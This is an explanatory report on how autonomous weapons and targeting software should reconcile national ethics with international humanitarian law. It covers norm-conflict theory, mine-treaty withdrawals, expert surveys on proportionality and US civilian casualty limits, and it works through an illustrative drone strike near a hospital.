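# National values and international humanitarian law in autonomous weapons: whose standards should the machine follow?

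## Background: autonomous weapons, the law of war and national ethics

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Like any other weapon, it is subject to international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. A state that builds such a weapon also has its own moral commitments, which it writes into ethics codes, AI principles, doctrine and policy. These national values go beyond what IHL requires. The two sets of standards usually agree, but when they conflict, no operator is present to decide which one the weapon should follow, so someone has to decide in advance.

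### The weapons and the software

The definition above follows that of the US Department of Defense, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the standard view among states, the Red Cross and campaigners. It is so broad that it doesn't mention AI and counts a landmine as an autonomous weapon. In September 2026 a UN expert group in Geneva agreed on its own wording for "lethal" systems, which Lundgren and Wood also quote. It covers any system that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator stepping in. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. Lundgren and Wood think the UN wording is still too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. The breadth matters little for this report, because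 any weapon that picks its own targets, including a landmine triggered by weight, picks them by some standard.

One autonomous weapon already in use is the close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. A person supervises it and can call off an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL) worldwide, describes this as typical of present practice in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. It says militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. A ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea raises few questions about whose ethics it embodies. But the ICRC also says militaries are widening the range of targets and situations, for instance with loitering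 munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find a target.

A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a person to approve. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery (Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, 2026). According to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*, the programme now combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, flags potential targets for human analysts and passes on their decisions. By March 2026 the US military was using Maven in all its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

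Maven's founders presented it as support for human decisions. Legally, it differs greatly from an autonomous weapon because a person approves each strike. That difference matters less than it seems when choosing whose standards the software should follow, because an analyst with time to review ten targets may never see one that the software ranks fortieth.

### Why the standards come first

A soldier who has an enemy convoy in view can look again, notice an ambulance, and hold off. An autonomous weapon can act only on what its makers and users set beforehand. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces this to two features of the technology. First, the weapon works from a preprogrammed target profile, a set of signs its sensors can recognise, such as a vehicle's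 shape, heat or speed. Second, something in the environment, rather than the user, triggers the strike. People can therefore decide to use force much further ahead than with older weapons, based on assumptions about future circumstances, and they may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where or when.

The ICRC concludes that a user activating an autonomous weapon must be able to judge whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. It thinks this is possible only with tight limits on targets, area and duration.

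Software also copies one standard across many weapons. An officer with odd views about acceptable civilian harm affects only the attacks that officer orders, but if a software release contains a standard based on those views, every aircraft that runs it will produce the same answer in the same circumstances until someone changes the code. A good standard spreads just as well, which is part of the appeal. Most states also would not want a weapon to revise its own instructions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, called on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

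So the decisive choices come early, many of them in procurement. In that phase, states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, noted in announcing a briefing on the subject in March 2026.

### The rules an attack must satisfy

IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. It places none on machines, a point on which the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed. Saying that a drone "complies with IHL" is shorthand for saying that the people who built and launched it have met their own duties. States and experts disagree about how much this implies. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. Under the first, IHL regulates effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Under the second, IHL also requires people to make the judgments. Three rules govern targeting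 under either reading.

**Distinction** requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank generally qualifies by its nature. A hotel may qualify while enemy troops sleep in it, but not after they leave. The rule protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. IHL also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

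*Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular target under attack. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, for example, but an attacker must still verify that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle.

**Proportionality** applies once the target is a military objective. IHL prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but no treaty sets a numerical threshold for "excessive". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, whether the actual harm turns out greater or smaller. Expected harm includes foreseeable indirect harm, such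 as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts a hospital's power. The ICRC notes a long-running dispute over how to measure military advantage, which several states assess for an attack as a whole rather than for its separate parts.

**Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take, so far as feasible, to avoid or reduce civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. Precautions include verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that do less damage, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one least dangerous to civilians. This duty is separate from proportionality, so an attack with modest civilian harm can still breach IHL if the attacker could feasibly have caused less. The ICRC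 applies the duty to the choice of weapon, so an attacker may have to forgo an autonomous weapon if another weapon would let a person cancel the strike in time.

### Treaties, custom and the review of new weapons

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the most widely accepted treaties in this field, and Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions* lists 196 member states. The Conventions deal mainly with people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands, such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians under occupation. The detailed targeting rules come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers international armed conflicts. The ICRC (2024) counted 174 parties to the protocol, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that Andorra acceded in June 2025, becoming the 175th.

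The United States is not among them. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, its main objection was to an article on non-state actors, not one on targeting.

States outside the Protocol are still bound by the three rules because they are also customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard themselves as legally obliged to. The ICRC's study of customary IHL lists distinction, proportionality and precautions as rules, and the United States accepts the core of all three. The details are less settled. Türkiye, also outside the Protocol, joined the consensus on the UN expert group's text in September 2026 only after making a reservation. According to the UN transcript, its delegate declined to treat the text as settled custom and insisted that its "musts" apply to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Two allies could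 therefore load the same drone with slightly different lists of legal duties, each correct for the state using it.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and a Geneva conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In cases that no treaty covers, IHL's long-standing Martens Clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The wording sounds more like ethics than law, and lawyers have long argued over how much legal effect it has.

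Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review before a weapon is fielded. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be able to predict and explain what the weapon will do. A later change to how the weapon selects or engages targets, such as a machine learning update, requires a new review. The review covers only legality, so a weapon could violate a state's ethics code and still pass.

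### Where a state writes its values down

Military ethics codes are the oldest place to look for a nation's values. The US Army, for instance, asks its soldiers to live by seven values, including honour and respect. Such codes describe the character of a good soldier but don't give targeting instructions that a programmer could use. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, gives more definite examples of what ethics might add to the law. The project was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one example, the law may permit a soldier to shoot back at a child who is firing, while the soldier feels morally obliged to look for another way. In another, a lawful strike may turn the surviving population into the next generation of enemies. The paper also adopts the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers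 must actively aim to reduce civilian deaths and accept some sacrifice themselves in doing so. This principle overlaps with IHL's duty of precautions, but Arkin and colleagues intend something above the legal minimum.

AI principles are newer and more general. The Defense Department has five, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A drone over a convoy could satisfy all five and still have several possible courses of action.

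Doctrine, the official guidance on how a force operates, can be more specific. British doctrine of 2022, which Lundgren and Wood quote, states that the United Kingdom has no armed autonomous aircraft and "no intention of developing them". IHL contains no such ban, so this is a purely national commitment. How much it rules out depends on the definition of "autonomous". An earlier British document applied the word only to systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a much narrower class than the American definition covers. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this definition served the political aim of rejecting autonomous weapons. The 2022 doctrine loosened the definition somewhat, but it remained narrower than the standard view.

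Rules of engagement are the closest thing to instructions a machine could execute. They are orders from a state or coalition saying when its forces may use force, and in the United States commanders work them out with military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues stress that they must comply fully with IHL, so they may be stricter than IHL but not looser. For example, a state can forbid its pilots to fire near a hospital even when the law would allow it, or require a higher commander to approve strikes expected to exceed a casualty limit.

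### A convoy beside a hospital

Arkin and colleagues illustrate their method with a case from Ronald Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. An armed drone flies a set route with authority to attack enemy troops, small convoys and tanks, but only inside zones marked out beforehand. In the second zone, it correctly identifies a convoy of enemy vehicles. A regional hospital is close by to the west, an apartment block that may be full of people is to the north, and a single stationary taxi is directly to the south.

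Arkin and colleagues give no numbers for the scene, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose the drone carries a large bomb and a small missile. A convoy that gets through will kill an average of 2 of the state's own soldiers, and the convoy is certain to get through if the drone holds fire.

| Option | Chance of stopping the convoy | Expected civilian deaths | Expected deaths among the state's own soldiers |
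|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 0.95 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Small missile | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is twice the chance that the convoy gets through, so for the missile it is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Using the bomb instead of the missile saves half a soldier's life on average and kills five more civilians.

The drone's choice may also depend on the values of the state that operates it. One state might put the safety of its own troops first and favour the bomb, which a military lawyer might reject because it was excessive or because the missile was feasible and less harmful. Another state might refuse on principle to fire anywhere near a hospital, and hold back where the same lawyer would have approved the missile. The drone can take only one of the three options, so someone must decide beforehand how it will choose. What should the machine do when national values and IHL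 differ?

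## When national values and the law really conflict

In the convoy example, one state would hold fire near the hospital although IHL allows the small missile. Another would drop the large bomb although a military lawyer might reject it. Both states' values differ from IHL, but only the second state may be violating it. People call both cases a conflict between ethics and law, which makes conflict look more common than it is. International lawyers have more exact terms, developed for treaties that clash with each other.

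### Two definitions of norm conflict

A norm may require an action, forbid it or permit it. In deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, O(a) means that action a is obligatory. O(not-a) means that not doing a is obligatory, so a is forbidden. P(a) means that a is permitted, so there is no duty against doing it.

On the narrow definition, two norms conflict only when one requires an act that the other forbids, so nobody can comply with both. The British lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who wrote about clashing treaties in the 1950s, spoke of a "direct incompatibility" when a state "cannot simultaneously comply with its obligations under both treaties". Yip (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, compares his wording with that of later theorists. A permission can never conflict with a prohibition in this sense, because the state can decline to use the permission. A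 post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, attributes this narrow definition to lawyers' presumption that norms do not conflict. Judges seem to share the presumption. Milanovic (2009), in *Norm Conflict in International Law*, observes that courts generally do what they can to avoid finding a conflict.

Under the wide definition, two rules also conflict when one permits an act, P(a), and the other prohibits it, O(not-a). *Fragmentation of international law* (Koskenniemi, 2006), a report for the UN's International Law Commission, uses a very broad version, in which a conflict exists wherever "two rules or principles suggest different ways of dealing with a problem".

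Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, also wants the definition of conflict to include permissions. Lawyers settle conflicts with rules of thumb, such as that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one and a special rule over a general one. Suppose an environmental treaty permits a state to restrict trade and a trade treaty forbids it. On the narrow definition there is no conflict, so these rules don't apply and the prohibition wins by default, even if the states meant the permission to prevail. Vranes prefers a test that goes back to the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, under which two norms conflict if obeying or using one breaches the other.

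Yip thinks both definitions are incomplete because they are based only on the wording of the norms. For example, an aggressor that occupies its neighbour's territory has a duty to restore public order there, by force if necessary, but the ban on aggression forbids it to use any force there. These duties contradict each other, O(a) against O(not-a), yet lawyers hardly ever treat this as a dilemma. One rule exists to prevent wars and the other to limit the damage once a war has begun, and an aggressor that lets an occupied city fall into chaos has broken both. For Yip, real conflicts come from incompatible aims, or from incompatible means to a shared aim. Legal techniques can settle only disputes about means, while disputes about aims also require politics.

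All these authors compare norms of international law with each other, and a state's ethics code is not such a norm. A strict international lawyer would say that a code can't conflict with a treaty, only lead a state to breach it. But the definitions still sort the cases well when one of the two norms is a state's own. Yip's distinction also applies. A code that bans a weapon to spare civilians shares an aim with IHL, while a code that puts the state's own soldiers first has a different aim, and no legal interpretation will remove that difference.

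### Four cases for the drone

Suppose the lawyer has ruled out the bomb because the missile is feasible and much less harmful. Under IHL, the drone may then either fire the missile or hold fire. The drone can follow both IHL and the national rule only if the national rule also allows at least one of these options.

| Relation to IHL | Example of a national rule | Options the rule leaves | Options left under both |
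|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter than IHL | Never fire near a hospital | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Permits what IHL forbids | Commanders may use any weapon that protects their troops | Bomb, missile, hold fire | Missile, hold fire |
| Requires what IHL forbids | Always choose the option that costs the fewest of our soldiers' lives | Bomb | None |
| Same rule, read differently | Take feasible precautions, but a missile that fails three times in ten is no feasible substitute | Bomb, missile, hold fire | Missile, hold fire, and the bomb if this reading is right |

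Under the narrow definition, a national rule conflicts with IHL only when it requires what IHL forbids. Under the wide definition, the two also conflict when one permits what the other forbids. This includes cases where a state permits a bomb that IHL forbids, and cases where a state forbids firing a missile near a hospital although IHL permits it. These two cases are logically symmetrical, but the law treats them differently. A state may set rules stricter than IHL, but it may not permit what IHL forbids.

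### Stricter values rarely cause trouble

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that IHL contains permissions as well as duties. States must not target civilians, but they may attack lawful targets and have no duty to do so. Under the targeting rules, then, holding fire is always lawful. A programmer could add a hundred national prohibitions to the drone's software without causing a breach, provided each one only rules out attacks.

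There are exceptions, because other parts of IHL require action. An occupying power that refused on principle to use any force could fail in its duty to keep public order. A subtler problem is that a state might ban the missile, perhaps because it picks its own target in the last seconds of flight, and then drop the bomb because no other weapon is left. On the illustrative figures, that would kill five more civilians. A lawyer could fairly question whether a weapon counts as unavailable when the state owns it but forbids itself to use it. The ban avoids this problem only if the drone holds fire instead of dropping the bomb.

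American policy on anti-personnel mines shows how easily a state can change a national standard that is stricter than its treaty obligations. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and most states have banned the anti-personnel kind under the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The United States never joined, arguing that it still needed such mines on the Korean peninsula, but the Biden administration restricted their use in a 2022 policy. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded this policy in a memo of 2 December 2025, lifting the geographic limits and letting combatant commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines. The treaties that bound the United States did not change.

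A British example is less clear. The Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, JSP 936, includes a principle of "human-centricity", which requires officials to assess a system's effects on everyone concerned, including the people it targets. They must ensure that those effects are "as positive as possible" and that any harm is outweighed. Sari and Evans ask whether killing an enemy soldier with the help of AI therefore needs an ethical justification that IHL doesn't require. If so, the British standard is much stricter than the law. The directive leaves the question open, so developers can't tell from it which standard their software must meet.

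### Many disputes are about what the rule means

States also disagree about what a shared rule requires. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions. Sari and Evans describe a minimalist reading, on which a state must control only its own forces and those acting for it, and a maximalist one, on which it must also act against violations by other states. The International Court of Justice has endorsed the maximalist reading. The United Kingdom takes a position in between, accepting a duty that covers everyone within its jurisdiction, including software companies, but not other states. So if a British firm sells a targeting system to an ally, the UK and a government that holds the maximalist reading will disagree about how much the UK must do to stop the ally from using it unlawfully.

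There is a similar disagreement over whether IHL requires people to make the legal judgments themselves. The ICRC holds that it does. Sari and Evans think people may hand even legal determinations to a machine if no rule excludes it and they make sure the results comply with IHL. A state that requires an officer to approve a drone's legal assessment before every strike may be doing more than the law requires on Sari and Evans's reading, but only the minimum on the ICRC's. Whether its rule counts as a national value therefore depends on which reading is right. Proportionality leaves even more room for such disagreement.

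Much of what people call conflict between national ethics and IHL is either a stricter national standard or a rival reading of the law. The British refusal to develop armed autonomous aircraft is a stricter standard, as was the Biden mine policy. The argument over human judgment is largely a dispute about what IHL already requires. Nobody has a proper count of real conflicts, and according to the Völkerrechtsblog post, scholars of international relations have produced no comparative analyses of norm conflicts of any sort. But open clashes are likely to be rare, because a government that wants more freedom than IHL gives it has easier options than defying the law, such as reading the rule generously or leaving the treaty.

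### When a state permits or requires what the law forbids

Ukraine's use of anti-personnel mines is the clearest recent example of a state permitting what a treaty forbids. Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Convention in 2005, and in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. UN News (2025) reported that the Landmine Monitor, which tracks compliance, had found indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones had apparently dropped. Ukraine could satisfy both its policy and the treaty by laying no mines, so the two do not conflict in the narrow sense. But each mine its forces lay under the policy breaches the treaty unless the suspension is valid.

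Ukraine maintains that its suspension of the treaty is valid. Its foreign ministry argued that the circumstances of the Russian invasion "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined. ICDS (2026), a defence think tank in Tallinn, reads this as invoking the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. It finds the argument hard to sustain, and rightly, because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war, so the outbreak of a war can hardly count as an unforeseen reason to set it aside. Abramson reports that the other parties rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025. Ukraine still claims to be acting within the law rather than asserting a right to break it.

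States that openly require what IHL forbids are harder to find, because governments seldom publish orders that break their commitments. One example is Hitler's Commando Order of October 1942, which required German troops to kill captured Allied commandos, even those who had surrendered. The law of the time already protected prisoners, so a soldier who captured a commando could not obey both the order and the law. General Anton Dostler had fifteen American prisoners shot in 1944 and pleaded superior orders at his trial. An American military commission rejected the plea, and a firing squad executed him in 1945. Like a code that requires the bomb, the Commando Order required what the law forbade, though few people would call it an expression of national ethics.

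Software can make a state's permission work like an order. An officer who may use the bomb can still choose the missile. But if the drone ranks its options only by expected deaths among the state's own soldiers, the bomb comes first, and the drone will drop it every time unless something in the software rules it out.

### What treaty law says about a breach

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) says that every treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith. Under article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform. So if the bomb is unlawful, it makes no difference whether a national code permits or demands it. An ethics code is an even weaker justification than internal law, since most such codes aren't law.

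Under article 46, the only exception to article 27, a state can escape a treaty if its consent manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule about who may conclude treaties. The exception concerns how the state joined, so a moral objection to the treaty's content doesn't qualify.

The enemy's conduct is no excuse either. A serious breach by one party often lets the others suspend a treaty, but article 60 makes an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. A state can't load looser rules into its drones just because the other side has stopped sparing civilians.

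### The lawful exits

A state that dislikes a rule can stay out of the treaty that contains it, as the United States did with the Mine Ban Treaty and Additional Protocol I. It is still bound by any rules in the treaty that are also customary law.

A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some provision or accepts it only on certain terms. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it made one about reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back into compliance. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, the United Kingdom would consider itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol forbids, solely to make the enemy stop. Its conditions included a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government, and it ruled out anything that the 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibit.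 So the British value that the state must be able to respond to attacks on its people became part of the terms on which Britain accepted the law. But reservations can't defeat a treaty's object and purpose or remove duties under customary law, and some treaties, including the Mine Ban Treaty, allow none.

A state's last option is to withdraw from the treaty, as five European states have recently done with the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Withdrawal takes effect after six months. The demining charity MAG marked the three Baltic withdrawals on 27 December 2025 and expected Finland's on 10 January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

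The treaty requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full, and all five cited the threat from Russia. Estonia's notice referred to "exceptional circumstances" arising from Russia's war against Ukraine. In a joint statement of March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had already said their countries were ready to use "every necessary measure" to defend their territory and freedom. The ICDS brief explains the timing by the treaty's rule that a state already at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. The five departing states, which all border Russia, withdrew before a war could keep them bound. Because of the same rule, Ukraine, which was already at war, tried to suspend the treaty instead.

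Additional Protocol I has a similar rule, with a notice period of one year, so a government can't drop the protocol's targeting rules halfway through a war. The five states are also still bound by the rest of IHL, including distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to every mine they lay. According to the ICDS brief, they reaffirmed their commitment to IHL in their notices.

Engineers therefore face a list of legal duties that differs between states and changes on particular dates. A Finnish system for laying anti-personnel mines would have been unlawful on 9 January 2026 but could be lawful a day later, with no change in the machine or the likely harm to civilians.

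### Lawful and right are separate questions

The five withdrawals followed the treaty's procedure, and most of the criticism was moral. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said he was "gravely alarmed", and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern. According to Global Rift, the Landmine Monitor recorded at least 6,929 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the highest yearly total since 2020. The governments replied that mines may deter or slow an invasion, which is also a moral argument. Both sides can agree completely about the Vienna Convention and still disagree about whether Finland should lay mines. Similarly, a person could think that Ukraine's suspension is unlawful but that Ukraine is right to use mines against an invader.

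The Vienna Convention determines what counts as a legal excuse, but citing a treaty to prove that states morally ought to obey treaties is circular. There are moral arguments for obeying IHL, but they have to come from elsewhere.

Sari and Evans argue that defence ministries should treat the legal and ethical requirements for AI as distinct. They accept that a lawful act may still be wrong, but they say British guidance has neglected the law by focusing on ethics. JSP 936 devotes almost fifty paragraphs to ethical questions and three to legal ones, and companies seem to treat it only as a statement of the ministry's ethics. A supplier could follow it carefully and still deliver a system that British forces can't lawfully use. The ministry would then have to pay for a redesign or risk a violation.

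Sari and Evans illustrate the problem with a training card from a toolkit that the ministry's own laboratory helped to develop. In its scenario, a commander orders an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system whose data about civilian movements are flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The card describes a "tragic outcome" and raises the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible. This ethical language makes a probable violation of IHL look like a misfortune. They argue that a commander who relied on the system without good reason to trust it, and ignored other available information, has violated IHL.

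Mixing national values with the law can also make a force too cautious. The card's commentary assumes that software should support human judgment and never replace it. Sari and Evans answer that the test under IHL is whether the people responsible have met their duties, however much of the work they gave to the machine. A ministry may still want the stricter rule, but it should know that this is a policy choice. The ministry has said that its ethical principles "do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations". It has not said whether they override legal permissions, so it is unclear whether the drone may fire its lawful missile beside the hospital.

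Sari and Evans's advice has a practical benefit that they don't mention. If engineers record where each rule in the drone's software comes from, they know what to change when a minister rescinds a policy or a state leaves a treaty, and they are less likely to delete a legal duty along with an ethical preference. These source labels work well for a ban on firing near hospitals but less well for proportionality, which Sari and Evans say nobody can reduce to a formula. Applying proportionality means weighing values that have no common measure, so a state has to make a value judgment to apply the law at all.

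## How much the law leaves to national judgment

An engineer programming a drone to respect proportionality will probably start with Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I. Chatham House (2018) calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial, but people can still disagree about how to compute it. Software needs a condition it can check, and the article sets no numerical threshold for when civilian harm is "excessive" relative to the expected military advantage.

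In the convoy example, the missing number determines which weapons the drone may use. Let V be the largest number of expected civilian deaths that would not be excessive for a strike certain to stop the convoy, and suppose this limit falls in proportion to the strike's chance of success. The small missile has a 70% chance of stopping the convoy and kills one civilian on average, so it is proportionate if 0.7 × V is at least 1, or V is at least about 1.4. The large bomb has a 95% chance and kills six, so V must be at least about 6.3. If V is 1, the drone holds fire. If V is 5, it may use only the missile, and if V is 10, proportionality allows either weapon.

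The duty of precautions has the same gap, because the word "feasible" leaves open whether the missile is an acceptable substitute for the more reliable bomb. Compared with the missile, the bomb raises the chance of success by 0.25 and adds five civilian deaths, or 20 deaths for each additional convoy stopped. An officer who puts V at 10 should find that too many and one who puts it at 25 should not, and the Protocol does not settle which of them is right.

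Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. He and his colleagues had hoped experts could supply it.

### Asking experts for the number

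De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether people who know the rule apply it the same way. They recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the ethics or law of war, and 234 American and Israeli officers, most with combat experience. They compared both groups with 960 ordinary Americans. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) had already published the scenarios and figures in Hebrew, in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*.

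Everyone read about the same imaginary war, in which State B has invaded State A to annex part of it. After two weeks of fighting, A gets a brief chance to bomb a target close to a densely populated area. In one scenario the target is the headquarters of B's general staff, whose destruction would have "considerable" strategic value. In the other it is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. The researchers stipulated that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so the question was only about proportionality, not precautions.

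Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose between four answers. They could say that A may attack only if no civilians would die, even if almost any number would die, or only if deaths would not exceed a number they filled in. They could also decline to judge. The researchers varied some details that ought to make no difference: the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether participants were told that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths.

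The table gives the median number of civilian deaths each group would accept, among those who named a number. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers.

| Target | Academics | Officers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Small air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would stop at 50 deaths or fewer, while another quarter would accept 500 or more. The averages are uninformative because a few very large answers pushed them into the thousands. Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of agreement, under which the spread of the middle half of answers should be no larger than the median. They applied it separately to American and non-American academics and to American and Israeli officers, and every group failed. For the headquarters, non-American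 academics came closest to passing, with a spread 1.15 times their median, and American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 times.

The experts did understand the principle. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, whereas laypeople split fairly evenly between accepting no deaths, a specific number of deaths and almost any number. On average, individual academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as they should. Irrelevant details such as the order of the scenarios affected the academics' answers but had no detectable effect on the officers'.

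Nationality explained some of the disagreement, but academic discipline and combat experience did not. American academics and officers gave higher numbers than the others and also disagreed more among themselves. The researchers suggest that these two facts are connected, because people are less sensitive to differences between larger numbers. Israeli and American officers learn the same requirement, but the Israelis were less willing to accept civilian deaths.

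De Wijze and colleagues conclude that the rule may not protect civilians reliably even when both sides try to follow it. Critics could object that only 66 academics and 99 officers, a minority of the sample, named a number for the headquarters. Respondents also weren't told what "considerable" strategic value meant. Two people with the same coefficient would give different answers if one thought that losing its general staff would end B's campaign and the other expected a deputy to take over by evening. Real commanders would know more and might agree more. But the engineer needs both the target's value and the coefficient, and the experiment suggests that a panel of experts is unlikely to supply either.

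### Casualty limits in American wars

Armed forces have needed such numbers for years, and some have set them. A casualty limit, for example, is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. American doctrine called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A former official told BuzzFeed News in *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that the number determined which level of commander had to approve a strike.

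The limits came out of an argument between commanders and lawyers, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the cell that operated Predator drones when the war in Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001. That day a Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking to his car with four other people. Gersten took them for bodyguards, but a lawyer at US Central Command in Florida regarded them as civilians and forbade the strike, and Omar drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that the command met some months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general who had a limit of six and saw four bystanders on the screen could tell the lawyers to stand down. If he is right, the limits, which campaigners now defend as a protection for civilians, began as a way to get strikes approved.

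The best-known limit dates from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recalled in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that "the magic number was 30". A strike expected to kill that many civilians went to the defense secretary or the president. Later figures come mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to Military Times (2016) and from an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2017).

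| Campaign | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Salon |
| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, troop surge of 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, much of the campaign under Obama | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Iraq and Syria, by April 2016 | Up to 10 in several areas | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, by early 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |

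The figures are not entirely consistent. Defense Daily dates the loosening against Islamic State to the end of 2016, but Military Times had already reported limits of ten by then. The limits were also local and brief, and a single limit could apply to an area as small as a city block for a few hours.

The law of proportionality was the same in these campaigns, but the targets differed, and so did how much the United States cared about the reaction to civilian deaths. The Los Angeles Times piece explained why the United States accepted zero civilian deaths in Afghanistan by its relations with the Afghan government, for which deaths from American airstrikes were a liability. The Pentagon accepted more in Iraq and Syria, where it saw a greater threat. A retired officer gave Military Times a similar explanation, citing the strategic value of the target and the local population's feelings about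 foreign troops. Of these two factors, only the target's strategic value is plainly part of the legal test.

A limit also depends on an accurate forecast. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in 2003 planners used old census figures to estimate how many people lived around a target, and that the Pentagon hardly ever compared its predictions with the actual deaths. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there, so no limit, however strict, would have stopped it.

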